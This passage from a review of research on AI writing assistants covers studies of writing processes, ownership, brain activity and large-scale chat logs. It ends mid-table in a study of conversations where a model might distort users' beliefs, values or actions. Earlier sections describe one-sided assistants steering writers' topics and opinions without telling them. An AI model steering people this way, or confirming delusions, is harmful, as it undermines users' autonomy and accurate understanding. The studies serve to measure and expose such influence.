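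The chatbot had much less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts. It had tried to change only their ratings of immorality, so the lasting change may be narrower than the title implies. Participants also rated the same cases each time, and some may have repeated an answer they remembered. Asking them after two weeks about a form of favouritism they had never discussed would show whether the conversation had changed a moral value or only their judgement of one manager.

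## Recordings of the writing process

A survey after the task can show that writers have moved towards an assistant's opinion, but not when or how. The finished text doesn't help much either, because a sentence typed entirely by hand may have started with a suggestion that the writer read and rejected.

A keystroke log stores every key press and its time. In an AI writing tool, it also stores when each suggestion appeared and whether the writer accepted, changed or ignored it, so a program can replay the session. Brain recordings are less direct because they show how electrical activity at the scalp varies while someone writes, but not what the person is thinking about.

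*Evidence-centered Assessment for Writing with Generative AI* (2024) compares logs of texts classed as the writer's own with logs of texts classed as the model's. In the first group, writers tended to move the cursor around and revise their own sentences as they composed. In the second, they tended to ask for suggestions and accept them, usually with little or no change. Such logs record that a writer accepted a suggestion but not why, so researchers also have to ask the writer.

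### Following one writer through a session

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and three colleagues asked 19 people in Britain and the United States to do the writing task from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment about social media, with the same kind of one-sided GPT-3 assistant. Right after each session, an interviewer replayed it, paused when a suggestion appeared or the writer accepted one, and asked what the writer had been thinking and planning to say. The team also analysed 1,291 logged sessions from the original experiment, including 462 by people who wrote without AI.

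One of the 19, known as P7, meant to write that social media helps people with particular interests find one another, with hobbies and philosophical debates as examples. As P7 began to type, the tool offered whole sentences on a similar theme, and P7 began reading them instead. The researchers call this step attention capture. The suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, when a writer is often working out the next sentence. P6, a trained writer, described the effect: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

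P7 then checked the suggestions for agreement. P7 wouldn't have written them, but accepted two because they "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". The researchers call this agreement-governed inclusion. It is a weak test, since a sentence can fit everything a writer believes without making the point they would have chosen.

The accepted sentences seemed generic, so in the last step P7 explained how social media connects people around the world and described a personal experience to show why it mattered. The researchers call this post-hoc personalisation. The writer supplies the examples and the voice, but they support a point that came from the model.

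P7 also cut "overall" from the model's claim that "overall, social media is good for society", because they doubted that the benefits outweigh the harms. Bhat and colleagues count this as a softening. But the claim is no weaker without "overall", and some readers would find it stronger, so the edited text doesn't express P7's doubt.

The researchers call this pattern reactive writing. A reactive writer begins by asking whether they agree with a suggestion, not what they think about the subject. P7's plan was close to the model's suggestions, so they didn't change the direction of the text much. P15 had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one critical suggestion after another because they "weren't wrong", and ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment. P1 read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and began accepting later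 ones before reaching the end.

Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. P5 disliked the favourable assistant and noticed that it was one-sided, but its suggestions provoked counterarguments, so they still affected what P5 wrote about.

### Where the time went

The logs show how little time the suggestions saved.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 269 seconds | 248–250 seconds |
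| Median time | 237 seconds | 213 seconds |
| Average share of text from the model | – | 31% |
| Time with a suggestion on screen | 72 seconds (simulated) | 109–112 seconds |

If writing time fell in proportion to the share of text accepted from the model, accepting 31% would save about 83 of the 269 seconds. The actual saving was about 20 seconds, or roughly 7.5%. For the median writer, who took 28 of 112 words from the model, the saving was about 10%.

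Suggestions were on screen for more than two-fifths of the average session, but people also pause when they write alone. The researchers therefore used the pauses of people writing without AI to work out how long suggestions would have been on screen for them, and got 72 seconds. They conclude that writers with AI spent at least the additional 40 seconds or so evaluating suggestions. They call this a minimum because writers may also have read suggestions during pauses they would have made anyway. But writers may have spent some of the extra time waiting for a suggestion to finish appearing or accepting it word by word.

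A log shows that a suggestion was on the screen but not whether the writer looked at it, which eye tracking could show. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, the plan for a randomised trial, proposes recording eye movements and pupil size while people write with or without ChatGPT.

### Suggested topics in the writers' own sentences

To find out whether the model's ideas spread beyond the text people accepted, Bhat and colleagues sorted suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as privacy, loneliness and staying in touch with family. They used language models to label the text and checked samples of the labels.

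The two assistants suggested different topics, and the essays differed in the same way. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, friends and family. The assistants were assigned at random, so they must have caused most of this difference. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the finished texts. People had written about half of that 14.5% themselves.

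The pattern held across topics. When a topic's share of the suggestions was 10 percentage points higher, its share of the finished texts was about 6.4 points higher, with 2.4 of those points coming from words the writers wrote themselves. Each additional suggestion a person saw on a topic was associated with about two more words of their own on it.

People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic also had 1.65 times the odds of writing something of their own about it. For example, that would raise the share who did so from 20% to about 29%.

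These last figures are correlations, and part of the influence may run from the writer to the suggestions, because someone who has started writing about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. Some topics are also so obvious that they appear in both people's writing and models' suggestions. A cleaner test would compare the two randomly assigned groups topic by topic, counting only the text people wrote themselves.

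The interviews partly make up for this weakness. P16 said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. This is direct testimony that an idea came from the model, though from only one person.

The essays written with AI also covered a narrower range of topics than those written alone. People often changed the wording and examples in suggestions, which would do little to widen that range. Writers in Jo and Raghavan's study, who could ignore a chat assistant's draft altogether, recovered more variety.

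### Why the writers felt in control

When the interviewer asked whether the AI had influenced the writing, P7 didn't think so, because they had rejected some of its suggestions. P2 noticed that the text had moved away from a neutral starting position but was comfortable with that, because they could always remove anything they disagreed with.

Both were right that they could reject or edit anything, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested. Suppose a writer believes that social media keeps families in touch but is hard to put down. The writer would accept a sentence making either point. If the assistant suggests only sentences about how hard social media is to put down, the text will be critical, even though the writer agrees with every line.

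Bhat and colleagues compare this to research on the news, which found that the press influences which issues people think about more than what they think about them. Reading carefully is therefore a weak defence. It helps a writer catch a false or badly worded suggestion, but not notice an argument that was never suggested.

P2 may simply have been persuaded, of course, but all the help came from one side and nobody had told the writers so.

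The researchers suggest showing suggestions inline only when the writer's direction is already clear, and putting suggestions that might change it in a sidebar. They also propose offering several alternatives, so that a single polished sentence doesn't look like the default.

### How far the pattern extends

This is a strong form of reactive writing because the assistant argued for one side and interrupted after almost every pause. It ran on a model from 2020, and everyone wrote about the same topic, where many people can agree with arguments from both sides. A tool that didn't favor a side would still draw the writer's attention and save effort, but it might not push the text in a consistent direction.

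The researchers didn't interview anyone who had written without AI, so the replays can't show how often people drop a plan when they write without it. Watching a replay reminds people of what they did, but they may still make up a sensible reason for it afterwards. The pattern also didn't hold for everyone. Three of the 19 participants experienced the assistant mainly as an intrusion, and P6 tried to type fast enough to keep it from appearing.

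A chat assistant responds only when the writer asks, which may change the order of work. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) recorded students writing essays with no, limited or unlimited access to a language model. Six of the eight students with unlimited access started the essay themselves before asking for help. Most students in both groups with access used the model in the last fifth of the session, and the most common requests were for ideas and arguments. Average writing time rose with greater access. With only eight people per group, the study is weak evidence, but it suggests that the interruptions come from the design of the tool rather than from AI assistance in general.

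### Brain activity and recall

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity as people wrote essays. The 54 participants came from universities around Boston. Over four months, each wrote three 20-minute essays on questions such as whether we should always think before we speak. The researchers randomly split them into three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, another could search the web without AI answers, and the third had no tools.

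Every participant wore an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, whose electrodes measured tiny voltage changes at the scalp. The researchers used these measurements to estimate connectivity, or how strongly the signal at one electrode depends on the signal at another. Connectivity was strongest overall in people without tools, weaker in people using web search, and weakest in people using ChatGPT.

That difference in brain activity is real, but it doesn't measure how well they were thinking. Kosmyna said in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity is neither good nor bad in itself, since it can mean deeper engagement but also inefficient thinking or overload. The groups were also partly doing different things. By the third session, many ChatGPT users were mostly copying and pasting, which takes less composing and typing than writing the text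 themselves.

Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group quoted correctly.

| Session | ChatGPT | Web search | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Second | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Third | 12 | 16 | 16 |

The first row became the study's best-known result. But participants in the first session didn't know they would be asked to quote from their essays. In the later sessions they did, and most ChatGPT users could then quote a sentence too. They seem to have been able to remember their essays when they had a reason to. The first session still shows that people who aren't expecting a test may hand in an essay without taking in its wording.

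Exact quotation is also a narrow test. The interviewers asked people to summarise their main arguments as well, which would be better evidence of understanding, but Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the original paper doesn't report those results. They add that sentences from a language model may be more complex and so harder to remember.

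### The fourth essay

The most widely noticed claim was that ChatGPT users build up "cognitive debt", meaning that saving effort now weakens their thinking later. This claim depends mainly on a fourth session, to which only 18 people returned. Nine of them had used ChatGPT before and now wrote without tools, while the other nine did the reverse. Each chose a topic they had already written about.

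The former ChatGPT users showed less connectivity than the group without tools had shown in its second and third essays, but slightly more than in its first. Kovanovic and Marrone (2025), in *ChatGPT and "cognitive debt"*, think this is because the group without tools had practised unaided writing under these conditions three times, whereas the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. The fairer comparison is therefore with the other group's first essay. To show lasting harm, the researchers would have had to have the former ChatGPT users write three essays without AI as well.

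The results and discussion sections give contradictory recall results for this session. In the results section, seven of the nine people now writing without tools quoted correctly from their essays, compared with one of the nine now using ChatGPT. The discussion section reverses the groups and attributes the poor recall to earlier use of ChatGPT. The two versions support different conclusions. The first suggests that people remember less of an essay when they write it with ChatGPT, whatever they did before, which is no evidence of debt. Only the second suggests that the problem continues after people stop using the tool.

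Human teachers and an AI judge also gave high scores to the essays that former ChatGPT users wrote alone, which is hard to reconcile with a decline in ability. But these writers reused phrases from their earlier ChatGPT essays and kept to a narrower set of ideas. The model may have had a lasting influence on them, or people may do this whenever they rewrite an essay on the same topic.

The study also has statistical problems. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study like this needs about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The small sample matters more because the study made so many comparisons. A cap with 32 electrodes has 32 × 31 = 992 directed pairs, and about 50 of them would appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold even if the groups didn't differ at all. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues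 couldn't tell how consistently.

They also object to counting "significant connections" because each count shows only where one group exceeded another, not how active a brain was overall. If handing over more of the work caused debt, web search should have harmed recall at least a little, but it had no measurable effect.

Kosmyna and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and local and that they tested only one AI product. They also didn't divide the task into stages, such as finding ideas and writing them down. Matching the EEG to a keystroke log would show whether connectivity was low while people pasted text, while they judged it, or throughout.

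### When AI adds to the work

A 2026 Iowa State University study reached a more favourable conclusion about how much students think when they write with AI. Abram Anders and Emily Dux Speltz followed 38 undergraduates through a course on writing with AI in the autumns of 2023 and 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Writing with AI demands more thought from students, not less, study finds*.

In one exercise, students had to get a model to produce a convincing falsehood, with invented events and sources, to teach them not to mistake fluent text for accurate text. In another, they designed their own assistant and decided which parts of a process to leave to a person. A journalism student found that ChatGPT's opening sentences for news stories broke the rules for writing such openings. The student got more useful help by explaining the rules to ChatGPT and asking for comments on an opening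 they had written themselves.

Anders and Dux Speltz conclude that effort moves from drafting to planning, judging and revising, and that students need to know their subject to do this well. In the logs from *Reactive Writers*, writers also spent time judging text, but this replaced some of their thinking about what to say.

The Iowa State evidence is students' written accounts of their own thinking, not recordings of it. The students were taking a course that taught them to be critical of AI, so some may have repeated what they had been taught to do. The researchers don't claim that the students became better writers.

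The Boston and Iowa State results can both be right, because the assignments were different. The Boston participants had 20 minutes to write an ordinary essay and were paid for turning up, regardless of the quality of their work. ChatGPT could do most of the writing for them. In the Iowa State course, students also had to find out where the model went wrong. Kovanovic and Marrone compare the Boston task to giving people calculators without making the sums harder. They write that examiners set harder problems when calculators arrived in the 1970s.

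It may also matter whether the writer or the model goes first. In the fourth session in Boston, people who had previously written without tools used ChatGPT. They asked it for information roughly three times as often as ChatGPT users had in the earlier sessions, and showed more connectivity than those users. They already had enough ideas on the topic for an essay, much as the journalism student already had an opening sentence. But there were only nine of them, and returning to a familiar topic could have had the same effect.

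Researchers could test this directly by letting some writers use the assistant from the start and having others write down their main points first. The logs would show whether the second group kept to those points once the suggestions began.

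## What people report about ownership and authenticity

Keystroke logs can show how much of an essay came from a model, but researchers have to ask writers whether they regard the essay as their own. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), writers used a 1-to-7 scale to rate their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I am the author of the text", which measured ownership, and "I had full control over the writing content", which measured autonomy. Other questions covered satisfaction and how much credit writers gave themselves and the model.

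People's reports about ownership and authenticity are good evidence of how they feel, but they don't reliably show who did what. Participants in *Reactive Writers* felt in control even though an assistant supplied many of their topics. People also don't always act as they feel. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work by Draxler and colleagues, whose participants often struggled to feel that AI-generated text was theirs even when they presented it as their own. Ownership is also different from agreement, since many of the writers in Röttger's experiments thought the model's paragraph was closer to their view than the one they had written.

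### Work made alone and work made with AI

In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 651 adults in the United States and Britain to recall and rate two creative works, one they had made alone and one made with AI. All of them used AI at least twice a week. Writing and visual art were the most common kinds of work, and few people had been paid for it.

The table shows average ratings from the second of the three studies, which had 250 British participants and was the only one the team preregistered.

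| Rating (1–7) | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| Connection between the work and the self | 5.43 | 4.15 |
| Love in the work | 5.60 | 3.92 |
| Effort | 5.39 | 3.86 |
| Positive feelings | 5.47 | 4.56 |
| Quality | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Guilt | 1.41 | 1.84 |

Authenticity here means having felt like oneself while making the work. The love score averages ratings of three statements, including "It contains love". Carson and colleagues adapted the statements from research on handmade goods, which people find more attractive partly because they believe the maker's love went into them.

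People reported weaker positive feelings, such as pride and inspiration, about the AI-assisted work, which suggests they enjoyed it less. They also reported more guilt, shame and disgust, but these ratings stayed below 2, so the main change was the drop in positive feelings. The authenticity gap also appeared in both American samples, at 1.19 and 0.85 points.

Participants chose which projects to use AI for rather than being assigned to work with or without it, although the paper calls the studies experiments. Someone might use AI for a flyer but write a poem for their daughter without it, and they would have put more love into the poem whatever tools they used. In the British study, 59 of the unaided works were crafts, hobbies or DIY, compared with 25 of the AI-assisted ones.

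Makers felt only slightly less authentic when AI had been more central to a work. The correlation was −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. If using AI caused the whole gap in authenticity, we would expect heavier use to lower authenticity much more than light use. Carson and colleagues conclude that almost any use of AI reduces authenticity, but the correlation could also be weak because much of the gap came from the choice of project, or from a low opinion of AI that people apply to everything they make with it.

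Effort explains some of the results. When the researchers adjusted for how much effort people said they had made, the gaps in quality and intrinsic motivation (doing the work for its own sake) disappeared, but the gaps in authenticity, love and positive feelings remained.

At Procter & Gamble, by contrast, employees randomly assigned to work with AI reported more enthusiasm than those who worked without it, but few people expect a proposal for a household product to express who they are.

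### What the love ratings can explain

Carson and colleagues think AI-assisted work feels less authentic because it contains less of the maker's love. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits a difference into a part associated with another measure and a part that isn't.

In the British study, the love rating was 1.68 points lower for AI-assisted work. Across participants, each extra point of lost love went with about 0.405 points of lost authenticity, a figure that follows from the published results. Multiplying the two gives the indirect part:

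1.68 × 0.405 ≈ 0.68

Love accounts for about 55% of the 1.24-point authenticity gap, leaving 0.56 points unexplained. When the team added effort, quality, uniqueness and expensiveness to the analysis, love's share fell to 0.51 points. Effort had the next largest share, at 0.16. Love therefore seems to explain part of the gap that effort does not.

The calculation can't show that love comes before authenticity, because people rated both in the same sitting. Someone who felt like themselves while painting may for that reason say the painting contains love, or a project's personal importance could raise both ratings. The calculation could give 55% in either case.

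The third study was designed to test whether changing how much love people felt would change authenticity. Of 200 Americans, about half read a passage on the passion that goes into creative work and described what they had felt passionate about in their own unaided piece. The others read that creating can be routine and described the parts they had felt indifferent to. Love ratings averaged 5.97 in the first group and 5.64 in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Authenticity ratings averaged 6.19 and 6.10. Since the passages did not reliably change love, the study can't show what happens to authenticity when love changes.

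The researchers suggest that love for one's own work may be hard to change. They also note that ratings this close to 7 leave little room for an increase. AI-assisted work, with a love rating of 4.69, had more room to rise, but they tested the passages only on unaided work.

Randomly assigning people to create something with or without AI would be a stronger test. Carson and colleagues avoided this because they doubted that anyone would feel love for a task set by researchers. Their concern is reasonable for a 20-minute exercise, but less so for a commission lasting weeks.

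### Suggestions based on the writer's own highlights

Designers have hoped to protect writers' sense of ownership by tailoring the model to each writer. Qin and colleagues tested one version of this idea with 46 people, who read two newspaper articles on opposite sides of an issue, could highlight passages as they read, and then wrote an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned 24 people to a version that based its suggestions only on their highlights and 22 to a version that used the full articles. They told people how their version worked.

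| | Full articles | Own highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the articles highlighted | 5% | 45% |
| Reading time | 6.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Share of the essay that was unedited AI text | 71% | 92% |
| Autonomy (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Credit to self (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.6 |

There were good reasons to expect the opposite. An earlier tool that learned a writer's style had strengthened the sense of ownership. People also tend to value things more when they have worked on them, and those with personalised suggestions had spent longer reading and had picked the material themselves.

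Qin and colleagues think the purpose of highlighting changed from understanding the articles to "feeding the AI". In the personalised group, people who highlighted more felt less ownership (a correlation of −0.45). In the other group, people who highlighted more also edited more.

The ratings may also just be accurate, since someone who wrote 8% of an essay has less reason to feel like its author than someone who wrote 29%. That would still leave open why people kept so much of the model's text. They may have found little to object to in suggestions drawn from passages they had already chosen. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also personalised the model's sources but not its style, so it doesn't show whether a tool that imitates a writer's voice would have the same effect.

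Both groups gave the model about the same credit, although one had kept far more of the model's text. People gave themselves less credit without giving the model more, so credit ratings don't behave like percentages of the work. Satisfaction didn't measurably differ between the groups either, though with only 46 people, the experiment could have been too small to detect a moderate difference. Still, a company that tracked only satisfaction might not notice that its users felt less like authors.

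### Thirteen writers and a Google experiment

Professional writers may lose more of their sense of ownership and agency than novices do. Carson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by He in which both fell further among experts than among novices.

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Google commissioned 13 published writers to each write a story of 1,000 to 1,500 words with Wordcraft, a text editor that ran on its language model LaMDA. They had eight weeks and could use the tool as much or as little as they liked. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) draws on the writers' journals and on interviews with them before and after the project.

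The writers found the tool most useful for ideas and background details. Speculative fiction writer Eugenia Triantafyllou called it "very useful for coming up with ideas out of thin air". Nearly all of them noticed that its prose had a bland default voice, and several compared it to a beginner's fan fiction. The novelist Robin Sloan wondered why he should use a tool that only added details he might have thought of himself.

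Several writers gave up the story they had planned and followed the suggestions instead. Aaron Winslow, who writes for video games, had more fun this way and thought the results were more original. This suggests that people don't always resent losing control, though it is easier to give up a plan for a commissioned experiment than for one's own novel. The writers also disagreed about whether a program should imitate their style. Ernest Hebert wanted one that could copy his and become "an extension of me", while Sloan saw little use in such a program because every good story has its own character.

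Three of the 13 were seriously worried about where the suggestions came from. One, the poet Allison Parrish, searched the web for each suggestion before using it, in case it copied somebody's work.

In August 2026, another author found the project and denounced its participants on Bluesky. Engadget's *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study* describes calls for a boycott and lists of names, with the label "The Shameful 13". Triantafyllou replied that she had not known the model was trained on copyrighted material and had not used AI to write her stories. She added, "I've come to hate LLMs". Wole Talabi, who had complained in 2022 of wasting time working out how to question the chatbot, wrote that he "saw how the sausage was made and rejected it".

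These statements seem sincere, but the writers made them while readers were threatening to stop buying their books. Writers who still liked the tool had good reason to keep quiet. The 2022 comments may be biased in the other direction, since Google was paying for the work and its researchers were asking the questions.

According to Engadget, the anger came largely from companies training models on books without permission and then selling a product that could put authors out of work. This objection is separate from authenticity, so a writer could face it even if they felt that every sentence of a story was their own.

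### Gains and stigma

Other creative workers report large benefits. Anthropic (2025) used an automated interviewer built on its own model, Claude, to question 1,250 professionals, including 125 creatives. Of the creatives, 97% said AI made them more productive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Debuts Interviewer Tool to Understand How People Really Use AI*, and 68% reported better quality, according to AIgazine. A web content writer said they went from 2,000 polished words a day to more than 5,000, and a photographer said they cut delivery time from 12 weeks to three.

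The same people worried about how others would see them. The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds* reports that many hid their use from colleagues. Winsome Marketing describes the 70% more mildly, as the share who mentioned dealing with their peers' judgement. It says the figure was similar in the general workforce, which would mean the stigma isn't specific to creative work.

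Anthropic sells the technology it was asking about, and people who dislike AI are less likely to agree to be interviewed by it. Nobody checked the gains people claimed against their actual output. Still, the interviews don't contradict Carson's ratings, because the photographer may be delighted to deliver nine weeks sooner and also feel less attached to the pictures.

### Whether the discomfort will pass

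The guilt may fade once nearly everyone works this way, but so far writers have become less accepting of AI. In November 2023, *The New Yorker* published a story that Sheila Heti had written with a language model, and Engadget describes the reaction as curious but essentially neutral. In October 2026, Britain's Society of Authors left an AI ethics charter less than two weeks after helping to launch it, because members objected that the society hadn't consulted them, according to Entangled Text's *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026).

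Public opinion can differ from practice, however. Friedman (2026), in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, finds that the online panic about AI bears little resemblance to what happens at literary agencies and publishers. According to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, some bestselling authors have complained anonymously that large publishers force AI tools on them. Cawley (2026), in *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI*, reports a survey in which half of adults said they would publish work made mainly by AI without disclosing it, though they think others should disclose it. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examined 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon. None disclosed whether they contained AI text, but a detector found substantial amounts of it in a large share of them.

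The norm also has exceptions. In *my open letter to that open letter about ai in writing* (terribleminds, 2025), an author hostile to generative AI accepts that writers shouldn't suffer for incidental use of it, or for what other companies do with their work.

These feelings may not fade together. Guilt and shame depend partly on what other people would think, so they should weaken as AI use becomes ordinary. If people feel a work isn't theirs because they made so little of it, that feeling could persist however common AI use becomes. Anger about training data might end if companies paid for the books, whether or not people had grown used to AI.

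To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions every year, anonymously. Surveying a new sample of AI users each year would be misleading, because it would miss people who came to hate the tools and stopped using them. The authenticity gap was smaller in the second of Carson's two American samples, which came from studies approved in April and July 2026, but the samples are hard to compare because the participants and part of the task were different. Researchers would also need to record how much of each work the model did, since "made with AI" will probably describe a larger contribution in 2030 than it does now.

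It would also help to repeat these studies in countries such as China and Indonesia, where people feel more positive about AI, as Carson and colleagues suggest. A quicker test would be to tell a random half of a group of illustrators, truthfully, how many of their colleagues use AI, and then ask the whole group about a recent piece they had made with it. If this information reduced guilt but didn't change the sense of ownership, that would suggest that the guilt comes from a social norm and the loss of ownership has another cause.

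## Records of everyday use

Nearly everyone in the experiments was doing a task that a researcher had chosen. The companies that run chat assistants hold records of people working on things they needed, such as a tenancy contract, a message to an ex or slides for Monday morning. These records also cover far more people than any laboratory could. Something that happens once in 1,300 conversations would probably not turn up in an experiment with 200 people, but a sample of 1.5 million conversations contains more than a thousand cases.

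Chat logs have no comparison group, so they can't show what the same person would have written without the model. They also record only the conversation, and rarely show what the user thought beforehand or did with the answer.

### How researchers study conversations they can't read

Anthropic studies conversations with its model Claude through a tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), and in spring 2026 it let three outside teams use the tool. *Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in a random sample. A program counts the multiple-choice answers and sorts the open-ended ones into groups, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The program drops groups with too few conversations or users, and researchers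 see only the descriptions and totals. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

Mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a figure. In the appendix's example, Claude is asked to judge each user's attitude to running. It might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is sedentary. Similarly, if Claude is asked to identify a problem in every conversation, it will report one even when there isn't one. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups.

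In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), the Stanford team in the pilot, tested each question on ten public conversations. At first the model's answers matched their own 56% of the time, so they reworded the questions until all ten matched. This is a weak test because a classifier that is right only three times in four will match all ten about 6% of the time by luck, and rewording until it passes makes a lucky pass more likely. The public conversations also lean towards casual and creative use, and some questions that worked on them worked poorly on Claude conversations. Small differences between percentages in such studies therefore mean little.

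### How people divide the work

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system to classify a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. In June 2025, writing made up 40% of work-related messages. About two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied, according to a passage from the paper quoted in National Review. That share includes translation. Editing and critique alone accounted for about 38% of writing messages (10.6% of all messages, compared with 28.1% for writing as a whole).

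Everyday writing with a model often starts from something a person has already written, whereas most of the experiments started with an empty page. The difference matters because models distorted readers' impressions of the writers in Röttger's study less when given a full paragraph to work from.

Writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in the year to mid-2025, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Total use was growing fast, so the smaller share of writing doesn't mean that people wrote less with ChatGPT.

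Shao and colleagues studied who led the work in 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, over two weeks in April and May 2026. The person led and the model assisted in 72% of them. In 18.2%, the model worked with little or no human input, much as it did for the self-automators among the consultants. This was most common for slide decks (58.7%) and converting documents from one format to another (53.3%), where it is easy to specify the result and fix mistakes.

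People adapted the model's output more often than they used it unchanged, and they took more care when the stakes were higher. Unchanged use fell from 21% on tasks with no lasting consequences to 13% on high-stakes ones, and the average conversation grew from 6.5 turns to 12.4. Part of this may come from the tasks, since a contract takes more turns than a recipe however careful the user is. Shao and colleagues point out that people may also edit the text after copying it into another program. The logs don't record those edits, so unchanged use may be even rarer. But the count of adapted output may also include people who asked for three rounds of changes and then sent the fourth draft word for word.

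In these conversations, 56% of tasks could affect other people or were hard to undo. Anthropic summarises this as over half of conversations, but 34% of conversations contained no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is about 37%.

### Collaborating and delegating over time

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, shows less collaboration on the same website. It sorts conversations into five types. Giving an order ("translate this document") and sending the result back for changes ("make it more casual") count as "automation". Working on a task together step by step, having one's own work checked, and learning count as "augmentation". Augmentation here describes a way of working, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues used the word to mean a measured gain in performance.

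Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) classified 57% of conversations as collaborative in the first study of the series. The share had fallen to about half by Anthropic's September 2025 report. It was 52% in November and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

These figures are well below Stanford's 72%, and the definitions probably explain much of the gap. Someone who sends an email back three times for changes is delegating by Anthropic's definition but could easily be leading by Stanford's. Each figure depends on how the researchers defined collaboration, so neither is the true share. The trend within the Economic Index is more informative, and on the website it has been nearly flat since late 2025.

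But the website covers a shrinking part of what people do with Claude. In the June report of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compares ordinary chat and Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks, with Claude Code, in which the model carries out many steps between instructions. When people produced a blog post or article through chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds. The median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. People left more decisions to the model in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, even when both tools ran on the same model. The report gives no new overall split between collaborating and delegating. If people are moving work from chat to Claude Code, delegation could be rising quickly while the share on the website stays the same. Delegation was already more common where businesses connected Claude to their own software, at 77% of uses in the September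 2025 report.

People can delegate work and still direct it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The CoTrace logs showed a similar division. The finding applies beyond programming, since the share of sessions spent on documents and data analysis doubled to about 20%.

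Users who knew their subject gave the model more work per prompt. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 model actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, about twice as often when the user had at least intermediate knowledge (28–33% against 15%). However, Claude judged users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether they corrected the model or the model corrected them. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look like a novice.

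*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) found that website users who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task step by step rather than delegate it. Their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjustment for task, model and country. The longer-term users may have learned how to work with Claude, but the sample doesn't include people who signed up when they did and then gave up.

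Anthropic has started to link logs with what users say about themselves. It analysed the recent sessions of about 9,700 people who answered a survey in spring 2026. Of these, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most said so about as often as the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because people can lose a skill while believing they are learning. The sample also leans heavily towards computing and management, and only 12% were women.

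### Beliefs, judgements and actions

Dividing the work sensibly doesn't guarantee that the result is still the user's own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might lead people away from reality or from their own values. They define people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their values, or their actions don't fit those values.

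They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The model might distort this person's beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by pressuring them, without their noticing, into putting the economy first when they care more about the forest. Their action would be distorted if they saw and judged everything correctly but ran short of time and submitted a comment drafted by the model that misstated their position. The resident who signed a weaker demand for Sunday opening than the one she had written is an example of this last kind. Losing a skill isn't disempowering by itself. For example, someone who has GPS isn't disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

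The team analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Distortion of | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The model confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
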